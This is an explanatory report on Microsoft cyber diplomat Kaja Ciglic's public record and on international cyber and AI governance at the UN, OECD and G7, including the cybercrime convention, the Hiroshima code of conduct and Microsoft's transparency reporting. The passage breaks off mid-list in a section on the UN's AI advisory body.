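# Kaja Ciglic on multilateral AI governance at the UN, OECD and G7

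## Who is Kaja Ciglic, and what has she said in public about AI rules?

Kaja Ciglic heads Microsoft's Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy team. The team represents the company in cyber diplomacy, in which states negotiate how they should behave in cyberspace, with others taking part.

More recently, governments have also begun to write international rules for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. In 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In September 2024 UN member states included commitments on AI in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

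Ciglic, a veteran of the cyber talks, has said rather little in public about rules for AI, and most of her traceable remarks on AI concern hackers. Her experience is relevant because people working on AI rules often look to cyberspace for precedents. Sadhvi Saran of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, made this point in July 2025 while moderating a Geneva panel that included Ciglic. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C5* (2025).

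### Career and current post

Ciglic's title varies between sources, but her job looks much the same. The most recent source, Help Net Security's interview *AI is speeding up nation-state cyber programs* (24 April 2026), lists her as Senior Director, Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy. A month earlier, Microsoft's *Cyberspace and the future of global diplomacy* (2026) listed her as Senior Director of Digital Diplomacy and head of the same team. At the Geneva panel, she was Senior Director of Digital Peace.

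She studied international relations and history, then European politics, at the London School of Economics. According to the biography on GFCE's *Kaja Ciglic* page, she was a director in the Brussels office of APCO Worldwide, a public affairs consultancy, where she worked on pan-European campaigns and clients' regulatory and antitrust problems. She later ran the firm's technology practice in Seattle. An early Microsoft biography, ITU's *Bio Kaja Ciglic*, lists her as a Senior Cybersecurity Strategist working on critical infrastructure, incident response and software security. She later led Microsoft's international cybersecurity policy work, and had moved to digital diplomacy by October 2019, when the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) interviewed her for its *Spotlight* (2019). Her background is in public affairs and regulation, and these biographies list no post in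 a foreign ministry.

She also sits on the Strategic Steering Committee of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), an international platform that helps countries build up their cybersecurity. The GFCE page naming her as a member is undated.

### Why a software company has diplomats

Some vocabulary is needed here, because the arguments over AI rules use the same words.

Governments make *multilateral* rules among themselves. Nemanja Malisevic, Ciglic's colleague and fellow senior director, explains in the Microsoft interview that only states, not Microsoft, can propose a treaty or ask for a change to the text in a formal negotiation. The team's work is therefore largely to persuade foreign ministries to adopt a position and argue for it.

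A *multistakeholder* process is open to companies, civil society and researchers as well as governments, but it need not give them equal power. Malisevic credits Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, with saying that outsiders should have "a voice, not a vote", and Ciglic used the same phrase in Geneva. Many processes fall between the two models. Ciglic praised the negotiations on the UN Convention against Cybercrime for letting outsiders contribute. But she said that Microsoft applies to take part in the UN talks on cyber norms every time, and that at least one state always blocks it. She thought three had done so most recently.

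A *norm* is a shared expectation of how states or companies should behave, and it is usually not legally binding. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and takes more work. Glen Prichard of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime told the same panel that the cybercrime convention had taken more than three years and 421 hours of active negotiation among 155 states, and that states still had to ratify it and harmonise their national laws.

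Norms are enforced more loosely. Moliehi Makumane of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, described how states write the UN's cyber norms into their national cybersecurity strategies, which lets others hold them to those commitments. UNIDIR also hosts a survey in which governments assess their own readiness to carry out the norms. Ciglic gave the example of due diligence, the expectation that a state will not knowingly let attackers operate from its territory. In her view, states violate this norm when they tolerate cybercriminals who attack other countries. Other governments can criticise or sanction such a state, but the norm itself provides no penalty.

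Malisevic gives a fairly commercial explanation of why Microsoft pays for all this. The company has a great many users, including governments, and people who trust cyberspace will use it and buy things for it. Ciglic puts more weight on responsibility, arguing that cyberspace has become a domain of conflict and that a company that sees so much of it ought to use what it knows. She told the Geneva panel that Microsoft sees close to 600 million attacks on user identities a day and tracks more than 80 trillion signals across its network. Both answers are the company's own account of its motives. The norms in question mostly restrain governments that hack, and so protect Microsoft's products, whereas rules for AI developers would restrain Microsoft itself.

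### Her public record

Ciglic has written for Microsoft's blog, where the *Digital Diplomacy* page collects the team's posts, and for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank whose contributor page for her is titled *Kaja Ciglic*. The news outlet GZERO Media has published several interviews with her and a podcast episode on cyber diplomacy from the series *Patching the System*. The following list includes these and the appearances already mentioned.

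| Date | Kind | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Interview | SIPRI | Conflict and technology |
| August 2021 | Company post | Microsoft | The next stage of cyber diplomacy at the UN |
| September 2022 | Company post | Microsoft | The Copenhagen Pledge, on technology that supports democracy |
| March 2023 | Article | ORF | Cybersecurity |
| December 2023 | Company post | Microsoft | Protecting the water sector from cyberattack |
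| Undated | Video interviews and a panel | GZERO Media | State cyberattacks, spyware and the firms that sell it |
| Undated | Podcast | GZERO Media | What cyber diplomats do |
| July 2025 | UN panel | Digital Watch | UN cybersecurity talks, with remarks on AI |
| March 2026 | Company interview | Microsoft | Cyber diplomacy, with a remark on AI |
| April 2026 | Press interview | Help Net Security | State cyber programmes, including their use of AI |
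| Undated | Membership | GFCE | Strategic Steering Committee |

Her dated public work through the end of 2023 is about cyberspace. AI comes up only in the last three appearances, each time as one topic among several. Help Net Security announced her as a speaker at the Span Cyber Security Arena conference in May 2026, but no account of that talk has surfaced, nor has any LinkedIn post by her on AI rules.

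### What she has said about AI

Her fullest remarks come from the Geneva panel of 10 July 2025 at the WSIS Forum, a UN gathering on the information society. ITU's *WSIS Action Line C5* (2025), the official session page, lists AI among the topics, though the main subject was cybersecurity.

When Saran asked which risks were most urgent, Ciglic said she was less optimistic than the other speakers, because states reach consensus in small steps while the threats get worse by the day. She listed ransomware, the growing cooperation between state hackers and criminals, and the spread of real-world conflicts into cyberspace. She was more cheerful about AI. She said defenders were using it much more, to search for vulnerabilities, cope with a volume of attacks that no human could handle, and get recommendations on what to do. Attackers had started to use it too, but not consistently or at scale. With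 a few exceptions, they used it for routine tasks, such as drafting better phishing emails or collecting addresses. It was not producing new kinds of attack, which had been an earlier fear.

That described mid-2025. Nine months later her emphasis had changed, so the date matters when quoting her on AI and hacking. In the Help Net Security interview, she said that automation and AI had sped up state cyber operations. Citing "multiple assessments", which she did not name, she said states and groups aligned with them were using these tools to scale up reconnaissance, exploit vulnerabilities and run influence campaigns more persistently, which lowered the barrier to sustained activity and put defenders under more pressure.

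Neither of these passages is about rules, but one short part of the Geneva transcript is. Saran had asked what the UN could do to bring state-led talks closer to industry and technical experts. Most of Ciglic's answer dealt with access, but towards the end she suggested that states could also discuss new technologies, including AI, and how existing norms work in practice. The transcript is badly garbled here. One sentence seems to have lost or gained a "not", and others break off in the middle. The clearest fragment is "The vast majority of the time you can take the existing laws".

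Ciglic most likely meant that existing law will mostly be enough, that AI may call for a new norm in a few unusual cases, and that governments should discuss with companies and civil society how that law applies, without necessarily making new law. Saran seems to have understood her that way. She replied that a UN inter-agency group had found more than 60 existing international instruments that apply directly to AI. Ciglic did not comment on that figure.

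She made the remark in answer to a question about UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace, and the claim is quite strong within that field. If states have agreed not to attack one another's hospitals, it hardly matters whether a person or a model wrote the attacker's software. The claim would be much bolder if applied to AI in general, because cyber norms for states do not settle what tests a company should run before it releases a powerful model, or what it should tell governments about the results. Nothing else in her traceable remarks suggests that she meant it that broadly, so the narrower reading is safer.

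Her remaining statement is in the March 2026 Microsoft interview. Asked what lay ahead for cyber diplomacy, she said there was still work to do in understanding what AI means for online security and for diplomats. She pointed to the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which UNIDIR leads, as a way to turn high-level debate into guidance and safeguards that governments and industry can put into practice. She thought diplomatic discussions were heading that way. She was endorsing, on Microsoft's website, a project that her employer helped to launch, and she did not say what the safeguards should be.

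The only statements found from Ciglic on the main international initiatives are one on RAISE and the garbled remark about AI in the UN's cyber talks. No statement by her was found on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the OECD AI Principles or the AI commitments in the Global Digital Compact. She may well have made one, since panel remarks and social media posts are easy to miss and much diplomatic work happens without a transcript.

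### Who handles AI at Microsoft

Ciglic's record on AI is thin because AI governance is mostly other people's job. Her field is peace and security online, while Kate Purchase leads Microsoft's international AI governance work.

On its web page, Ciglic's team at Microsoft lists RAISE as one of its partnerships and says the aim is to bring the use of AI in national security into line with international law and norms. But her colleague Michael Karimian, a director on the Digital Diplomacy team, has done most of the visible speaking in this area. His Singapore International Cyber Week *Speaker* biography includes AI security in his remit. He was the Microsoft speaker on the programme of UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025*, which the institute organised as part of RAISE, and again at its *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026*. Ciglic was on neither programme.

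Erica Moret, Microsoft's director for the UN and international organisations, was the company's speaker at a session on global AI governance at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual multistakeholder meeting on internet policy (Freedom Online Coalition, *FOC Engagements at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum*, 2025). At a more senior level, Lisa Monaco, a former US deputy attorney general who joined Microsoft in 2025, has a remit covering both cybersecurity and AI governance.

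Ciglic speaks from her own work when she describes how states negotiate over a technology, how they exclude companies from the talks, and what hackers do with AI. Her view that existing law is mostly sufficient deserves attention because she has long experience of the UN's cyber talks, but it is a passing comment in a damaged transcript and shouldn't be treated as Microsoft's policy on AI regulation. Similarly, Microsoft's endorsement of a G7 code or an OECD principle is evidence of what the company wants, not of what Ciglic thinks.

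## What does she conclude from two decades of cyber diplomacy?

Ciglic thinks the UN's cyber talks produced sensible rules, but slowly, largely behind closed doors, and without any penalty for states that break them. She made most of this argument in 2020 and 2021, partly with her Microsoft colleague John Hering. In later remarks on the UN cybercrime convention, she also warned about binding treaties.

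### How the UN talks grew

In 2004 the UN convened a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on security in cyberspace, and five more groups followed. The early groups had 15 member states and the last had 25, according to Paris Call Working Group 3's *Advancing the UN negotiations with a strong multistakeholder approach* (2021). The groups agreed on reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, according to Digital Watch's *1st Meeting of the third substantive session of the Open-Ended Working Group*.

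In the 2015 report, a small committee of experts recommended eleven voluntary norms. Three prohibit states from harbouring attackers (the due diligence norm), damaging another state's critical infrastructure and attacking its computer emergency response teams. The others cover matters such as supply chains, reporting software flaws, human rights and cooperation against crime. The General Assembly then agreed by consensus that the report should guide every member state.

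The talks stalled in 2017. A year later, on Russia's initiative, the UN set up a parallel forum open to all 193 member states, the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG). Both forums produced reports in 2021. Microsoft's *UN makes critical progress on cybersecurity* (2021) welcomed the OEWG's report as the first of its kind from a group with open membership, and praised the group for taking more input from companies. *Editorial introduction vol 6.3* is less enthusiastic. It describes the report's main achievement as getting every state to adopt norms that smaller groups had already agreed. That still matters, since most governments had played no part in writing those norms.

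A second OEWG ended in July 2025 with agreement on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive plenary on 20–24 July 2026. It works in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. States still disagree, as they did before the Mechanism existed, about whether the existing norms are enough. Some think they are and want them carried out, while others want new binding obligations. Russia pressed for binding agreements again in July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian association that takes part in the talks.

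### The argument for opening the talks

Ciglic and Hering (2020), in *The future of cyberspace*, described cyberspace as a "fifth domain" of conflict, after land, sea, air and space. Their examples include the 2007 attack that knocked Estonian banks and government services offline, and NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and that the White House estimated did more than $10 billion of damage. During the pandemic, criminals and states attacked hospitals.

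Ciglic and Hering gave several reasons why ordinary diplomacy works poorly in cyberspace. Negotiations move slowly compared with technology. Attackers are hard to identify, and harder still to tie to a government. Every point of connection can act as a border, so it is difficult to say where a state's legitimate interests stop. Private firms also led the development of cyberspace. Ciglic and Hering therefore wanted enforceable rules, and new institutions that included more than governments.

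In *A multi-stakeholder foundation for peace in cyberspace*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Ciglic and Hering (2021) made a historical case for a multistakeholder approach to peace in cyberspace. They started with what "multistakeholder" meant in early plans for governing the internet. The Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted at a UN summit in 2005, referred to "all stakeholders", as HCSS's *Cybersecurity, Internet Governance, and the Multistakeholder Approach* (2021) recounts. Governments had little choice but to involve others, since thousands of engineers develop the internet and tens of thousands of private bodies manage it. But they treated security as their own business, and the UN's Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) had no members from outside government.

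Ciglic and Hering then traced the idea through the period when states began to treat cyberspace as a domain of conflict. From 2004, the UN dealt with the problem through temporary groups, most of which admitted only a few states. Online conflict between states grew over the same years.

Outsiders responded by building their own forums. The article covers five from 2018 or later: the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the Charter of Trust, the Let's Talk Cyber dialogues and the Contract for the Web. The Tech Accord is a coalition of companies that promise, among other things, not to knowingly undermine security online. The Paris Call also includes governments, and by November 2021, 79 states and 706 companies supported it, according to Paris Call Working Group 3. Ciglic and Hering concluded from this that the UN should design its next round of talks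 to deal with escalating conflict and make full use of input from outsiders.

The history is fair, but it isn't enough to support the whole conclusion. Attacks rose while the talks were closed, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, and attacks kept rising after 2021, when the talks were somewhat more open. The practical argument is better. Companies run the networks and see the attacks, so diplomats who never hear from them will miss things.

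Ciglic's most concrete proposals are in *The next chapter of cyber diplomacy at the United Nations beckons*, a Microsoft post she published on 30 August 2021, a week after the last GGE report came out. She liked the report's list of sectors that states should not attack, which included health care, energy, water, finance and elections. But she complained that the experts had confirmed international law applies online without explaining how, and had scarcely mentioned companies or civil society.

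She wanted states to think about citizens' rights and livelihoods as well as competition between governments. She asked for a permanent body, because the problem would outlast any temporary group. She also wanted minimum standards for consulting outsiders, in writing and in person, and consequences for states that broke the rules.

The UN has set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, but only after the new OEWG finished its five-year term, a delay Ciglic had warned against. Access for outside organisations has gone worse. When the Mechanism first took applications from them, states blocked 50 of the 92 applicants, according to EU Cyber Direct. A single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. More than 30 organisations and experts protested in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). Defenders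 of the procedure reply that states agreed to it by consensus.

The Mechanism's two thematic groups, one on specific threats and the other on capacity building (helping states improve their defences), may be more open. Their first meetings were scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, but in July states were still arguing over which experts could attend.

### How Microsoft works on a text it cannot amend

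The UN cybercrime convention is the best-documented case of Microsoft's indirect influence. One example is Article 28.4 of the 2024 draft, which would let a government compel anyone who understood a computer system to provide the information needed to search it. Microsoft feared that a state could secretly use this on a visiting IT specialist.

Microsoft could not propose amendments itself, so its submission to the final session, *Cybercrime Convention Negotiations*, lists "minimum necessary changes" that a delegate could more or less copy out. They include deleting Article 28.4 and changing "may" to "shall" in two of the clauses that define crimes. Microsoft also wanted every offence to require criminal intent, to protect researchers who break into systems in order to report their flaws.

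Microsoft also chose its arguments for the audience. The submission opens with national security rather than the cost to technology companies. Microsoft warned that a foreign government could use Article 28.4 to force someone to reveal state secrets or details of critical infrastructure. A foreign ministry is likely to care about that even if it has no interest in Microsoft's problems.

Microsoft then needed governments to put forward the proposals. It backed human rights safeguards that came from Canada and New Zealand and that negotiators had already put into the draft. It is hard to tell how much its support mattered, since both governments might have pushed for the safeguards anyway.

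Microsoft also had allies at the talks and outside them. The Tech Accord, of which it is a founding member, sent a delegation. Its head, Nick Ashton-Hart, joined Katitza Rodriguez of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, on GZERO's *Would the proposed UN Cybercrime Treaty hurt more than it helps?* (2023), a podcast made in partnership with Microsoft. Ashton-Hart later told Lawfare more bluntly that investigators need data that companies hold, and asked how much cooperation states could expect with a treaty those companies considered harmful.

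Some of the work starts years before a vote. In December 2021 Ciglic moderated *The Next Chapter of UN Cyber Dialogues* (2021), an IGF session with government diplomats that Hering had helped to organise. Two years earlier the German Marshall Fund (2019) had published a paper supporting multistakeholder cyber talks, also in partnership with Microsoft.

This effort had mixed results. Microsoft wanted negotiators to use the word "cybercrime" instead of a much vaguer phrase about using technology "for criminal purposes", and the convention's title now uses it. But the title also includes the sharing of electronic evidence of "serious crimes", and Microsoft had wanted to limit cooperation to a short list of computer offences. Article 28.4 also seems to have stayed in the text. Ciglic said after the negotiations that a prosecutor could go straight to a local Microsoft employee for data, and that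 the employee might be barred from telling the company.

### The cybercrime convention as a warning

Ciglic discussed the convention on the podcast of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law (2023), shortly before negotiators took up the first full draft. The conversation covered the treaty's origins and scope, its most contentious provisions, and the role industry and civil society should play.

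She gave much more detail in December 2024, after a UN committee had adopted the text, on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, in *A Couple of Rats Pick Up New Tricks, Un Proposes Cybercrime Treaty* (2024). She put much of the blame on the first draft. In her view, Russia, which had proposed the treaty in 2017, wanted to restrict free expression more than crime. Other governments, companies and civil society had improved the text a good deal, but they had spent their time and political capital on removing bad provisions. She thought even a blank page would have been a better start.

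Her second complaint was about definitions, because Ciglic wanted a narrow treaty in which the same act was a crime in every country that joined. The UN convention covers a broad range of crimes and leaves a lot to national law, so a government whose laws give dissidents or security researchers little protection can apply it under those laws. The Budapest Convention, an older cybercrime treaty with about 70 members, has explanatory guidance to limit this problem. The UN convention had no such guidance when she spoke.

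She also doubted that the new treaty would catch many criminals. States already have ways to cooperate against ransomware gangs, but some choose not to because the gangs bring in money or work with their security services, and a new treaty does not change that. She worried more that the UN had endorsed ideas that authoritarian governments previously applied only at home.

These negotiations are awkward for her 2021 argument. Ciglic said that outsiders had better access to them than to any earlier UN negotiations, and in Geneva she presented them as the model for the norms talks. Yet she hopes the United States will never adopt the resulting treaty, while she supports the eleven norms, which came out of closed GGE meetings. She explained that states had let outsiders speak but had "not always listened", and that the first draft caused the problems. That is plausible, but it means that access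 alone does not produce a good text.

The convention's supporters see it differently. John Brandolino, a UN official, told the United Nations that it is the first global agreement to criminalise online child sexual abuse material, and that it encourages states to help victims. Speakers at a panel reported in Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention* admitted that it was imperfect but thought it gave countries a baseline for working together. Ciglic partly agrees. She said that most countries outside the Budapest Convention have no such treaty to use, and that many need the training the new one promises.

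The disagreement is about whether a flawed treaty is better for those countries than none. Microsoft argued in its submission that "no outcome is better than a bad outcome" and that more states should join Budapest. Getting them to join is difficult. Ciglic herself described Budapest as more or less an EU and US treaty, which may be one reason so many governments have stayed out of it.

The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024 despite Microsoft's objections, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Canada, whose safeguards Microsoft had supported, stayed away from the ceremony but unexpectedly signed in July 2026, according to the Law Bytes Podcast (2026). The treaty takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. For this stage, Ciglic advised persuading individual governments either not to ratify or to write strong safeguards into their own laws if they do.

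### The lessons

Ciglic does not set her lessons out as a list. The table paraphrases them from her articles and interviews.

| Lesson | Where she gives it |
|---|---|
| Companies and civil society should have a guaranteed hearing before states decide, but no vote. | Ciglic and Hering, 2021, for the hearing; the Geneva panel in Digital Watch, for "a voice, not a vote" |
| A lasting problem needs a permanent forum. | Her August 2021 post for Microsoft |
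| States that break norms should face consequences. | The same post |
| Agreeing that international law applies achieves little until states say how. | The same post |
| The UN should draw on work that coalitions do outside it. | The same post |
| A bad first draft is very costly to repair. | Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, December 2024 |
| A binding treaty needs narrow definitions and its own safeguards. | The same podcast |
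| Poorer countries need practical help, or they may accept harmful texts that seem to offer it. | Her March 2026 interview with Microsoft |

The two lessons about drafting rest mostly on a single negotiation, which Russia started, so they may be as much about Russia as about treaties. In the March 2026 interview, Ciglic traced the problem of definitions to a wider split between governments. Western governments use "cybersecurity" to mean the security of the internet's infrastructure, while Russia prefers "information security", which also covers what people say online. China takes a view similar to Russia's. The choice of term can therefore affect whether a treaty deals with hacking or with speech.

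### Do the norms change anything?

*Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (Devanny, 2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, dismissed the eleven norms as "perfunctory, self-evident truths" that states often ignore. Joe Devanny, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that cybercrime has got worse since states agreed not to harbour attackers, as has the practice of hiding malware in another country's infrastructure for later use. Offenders face little beyond embarrassment. The diplomats who negotiate the norms don't control their own countries' military and intelligence agencies, which may have no intention of following them.

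Devanny thought capacity building was the one clear success, though the United States and Britain were cutting their programmes. He expected more from regional and bilateral work than from the UN, and wanted states to put more pressure on offenders.

Makumane of UNIDIR, who had spoken alongside Ciglic a few weeks earlier, gave the best available reply. She pointed to the national strategies that now include the norms and said that the Security Council had held many meetings on the same issues. This is good evidence that governments accept the norms, but not that they obey them. Devanny himself cited the political scientist Martha Finnemore, who compared norms to managing a chronic illness rather than curing one. By that standard, norms work if states would behave worse without them, which nobody can observe directly.

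Ciglic agrees with more of this than one might expect. She called for consequences in 2021, and in 2025 she accused states of violating the norm against harbouring attackers. But she and Devanny differ over the remedy. She wanted a standing UN forum, while he doubts that another forum is what the field most needs. The evidence so far mostly supports his view of how states behave. It is too early to say who is right about the forum, because it has held only one substantive plenary.

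### Microsoft's own interests

The other serious objection is that companies are not neutral experts. Microsoft has a commercial interest in trust online, as Malisevic admits. Acting on several of its criticisms of the cybercrime convention would also have protected Microsoft, which does not want foreign police secretly ordering its staff to hand over customers' data.

Industry has also helped produce a fair amount of the case for its own inclusion. The German Marshall Fund paper was a joint project with Microsoft, and the Tech Accord chaired the group behind the Paris Call study. Microsoft also helped launch at least two of the five initiatives that Ciglic and Hering discuss. The sources are therefore less independent of one another than they look, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

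Microsoft usually answers that it wants a voice and not a vote, which leaves states free to ignore self-serving advice. That is formally true, but Ashton-Hart's warning suggests that a non-voting participant can have a lot of influence when a treaty won't work without its cooperation. A more persuasive answer is that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has no cloud business to protect, also criticized the draft.

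The problem would remain even with wider access, because organisations with the staff to use that access would benefit most. EU Cyber Direct expects the expertise in the new thematic groups to come mainly from well-funded organisations in Europe and North America unless others get help to take part.

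## What have the G7, the OECD and the UN agreed on AI, and where does Microsoft stand?

Microsoft has found it much easier to join international discussions of AI than the UN's talks on cyberspace. The OECD gives business a standing seat, the G7 asks developers to report on themselves, and companies can speak at the UN's new AI forum. But the resulting texts are voluntary, and hardly anyone checks whether governments or companies follow them. There is no known statement from Ciglic on these texts, so this section relies on her colleagues and company documents for Microsoft's position.

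### The OECD principles

The OECD's member governments adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, based on a proposal by a group of experts. Yoichi Iida, who chairs the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, traced the idea to a 2016 Japanese proposal. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025), he called the result the first intergovernmental principles on AI.

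Five of the ten principles are about values. AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent and explainable, and be robust, secure and safe, and the people behind it should be accountable. The other five are recommendations to governments, which should:

- invest in AI research and development
- support the data, infrastructure and software that AI needs
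- adapt regulation and provide places to test new systems
- prepare workers
- cooperate internationally

The OECD updated the text in 2024, as CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* notes. Among other changes, the OECD now calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm, and the new version covers misinformation.

The OECD's principles are so general that a government could satisfy the one on transparency either by requiring a label on chatbots or by making developers publish their training data. The OECD therefore has a Working Party on AI Governance, made up mainly of national officials, to help governments apply the principles. According to the OECD, the group reviews national policies, looks for lessons in them and develops practical guidance. It does not punish governments that ignore the principles.

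They have still had some influence. Iida said that Japan's 2025 AI law reflects many of them, though Japan started the discussion and was about the most likely country to follow them. The OECD has also widened its reach by merging with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The partnership now has 44 members, including India, Brazil and Singapore, which do not belong to the OECD.

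Companies take part through Business at OECD (BIAC), which joins the working party's discussions and nominates experts to an advisory network. Trade unions, civil society and internet engineers can do the same. Governments make the decisions, so this arrangement is close to the "voice, not a vote" that Ciglic wants at the UN, except that business has a permanent place at the OECD.

Owen Larter spoke for Microsoft at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2023. According to the machine-generated summary in Digital Watch's *Evolving AI, evolving governance* (2023), he said that the company had based its internal Responsible AI Standard on the OECD principles. That may slightly overstate the OECD's influence, because Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) traces the Standard to six principles of the company's own, which it formally adopted in 2018. The two lists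 overlap so heavily that both accounts could be true, but it is hard to identify anything Microsoft does only because the OECD asked it to.

### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and the EU also takes part. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. On 30 October 2023 they welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct, and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the code (G7, 2023).

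The code has eleven actions, which CSIS and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* both summarise. Developers should:

1. Identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using tests such as red-teaming, in which experts attack the system on purpose.
2. Look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
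5. Adopt policies for governance and risk management, and tell the public about them.
6. Invest in security.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on safety and on risks to society.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them.
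11. Protect data quality, personal data and intellectual property.

The code does not define "advanced" AI, and it closely resembles policies G7 governments already had, which presumably made it easier to agree on. CSIS argued that such a code could still have practical effect, because companies could write it into contracts, courts could refer to it when deciding liability for harm, and governments could copy it into law.

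In March 2024 G7 ministers asked for a way to monitor how companies applied the code, and the OECD developed a questionnaire. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which opened in February 2025. It had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, in seven sections, and each organisation chose how much to say. The OECD counted 19 reports in the first batch, which it published in April 2025.

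### Microsoft's first report

Microsoft filed on 15 April 2025, and its most specific answers concern dangerous capabilities. It tracks whether a model could significantly help someone build weapons of mass destruction or launch highly disruptive cyberattacks. It also tracks whether a model could complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research. Microsoft may release models it rates as low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards, while those rated high or critical get further review and more protection before release. It promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently.

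The company also explains how it tests products at scale. One AI model plays a hostile user in conversations with the system under test. A second model grades the conversations, following instructions from human experts. Staff compare its grades with human ones and adjust the instructions. Microsoft admits that the science behind such tests is immature and that many widely used benchmarks are a poor guide to how a system behaves in the real world.

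In 2024 Microsoft employees referred 396 cases to the team that reviews sensitive uses of AI, such as systems that could affect someone's legal status or cause serious injury. Generative AI was involved in 77% of the cases. More than 540 employees belonged to the company's responsible AI community, over half of them full time.

These answers cover procedures much more than results. Microsoft explains its risk ratings but doesn't give any model's rating, and it describes its grading model but doesn't say how often its grades differ from people's.

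Nobody verifies the answers, either. The OECD warns on its website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Outsiders can confirm some of what Microsoft reported from public evidence, such as its free red-teaming tool and the 40 notes it has published on the limits of its AI services. But Microsoft itself decides when it has reduced a risk enough, and outsiders have no way to know whether a high-risk model got the extra review or whether the company would pause a profitable product.

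In one partial exception, an independent body certified that Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that Microsoft has a management system for those products, but not that its most capable models are safe.

Microsoft's report is fairly typical in these respects. Bogen and colleagues studied all 24 reports filed by November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Few reports included error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate an organisation's existing practices from its plans. The researchers still thought the exercise was worthwhile because it pushed companies to assign responsibilities and find gaps, and gave customers something to compare. The Brookings Institution, which published the study, lists Microsoft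 among its donors.

### Version 2.0 and the latest reports

The OECD (2026) launched a simpler questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on 28 May 2026. It separates companies that build models from those that build or use applications, covers AI agents, and replaces some open-ended questions with tick boxes. This should make the reports easier to compare, which Bogen and colleagues had wanted, but it doesn't make the answers easier to verify.

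Microsoft helped develop the new version through an informal task force led by the OECD, IT Brief Australia reported, citing the company's 2026 transparency report. It therefore helped write questions that it would later answer. There is good reason to involve developers, because they know which questions are practical, but they have little incentive to propose questions that would embarrass them.

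By 19 November 2026 the OECD's website listed 35 reports from that year, 31 of them published on 2 October. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported again. A Paris transport operator and a Korean preparatory school also reported, so the scheme has spread well beyond the developers for whom the G7 wrote its code. Some important developers are missing from the list, including Meta, xAI, the Chinese laboratories and France's Mistral AI, which had pledged to report.

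Political support for the Hiroshima process is uneven. G7 digital ministers welcomed the revised questionnaire in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts from their June summit. The process has a wider following outside the G7, and its supporting group included 66 countries and regions by March 2026.

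Microsoft and CAIDP, an advocacy group that works on AI and human rights, both belong to the process's community of partner organisations. CAIDP praised the reports as a step towards accountability, but told G7 leaders in 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It wants enforceable laws, bans on some uses of AI, and a duty to shut down systems that escape human control.

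Business groups prefer the current arrangement. Business at OECD (2025) welcomed the questionnaire as a common format for companies to share what they do, voluntarily and "at the discretion of individual organizations". Microsoft took a similar tone in its own report, saying it wanted shared expectations for transparency and pointing out that the frameworks already overlap a great deal.

The two sides want different things from the scheme. A voluntary questionnaire can spread good habits among companies willing to answer it, and with 35 reports in a year, a fair number seem to be. It can do little about a developer that stays away or exaggerates. Tougher questions might not help, because Bogen and colleagues warn that companies may resist comparisons that expose their weaknesses, and that demanding too much detail could discourage them from taking part. Only a law could require reluctant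 companies to answer, and neither the G7 nor the OECD can pass one.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

All 193 member states have a say at the UN, which came to AI governance later. In 2023 the Secretary-General appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, made up of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. One of them was Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. In September 2024 the body's final report proposed seven things:

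- an international scientific panel
- a regular policy dialogue between governments
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build up countries' skills
- a global fund
- a framework for data
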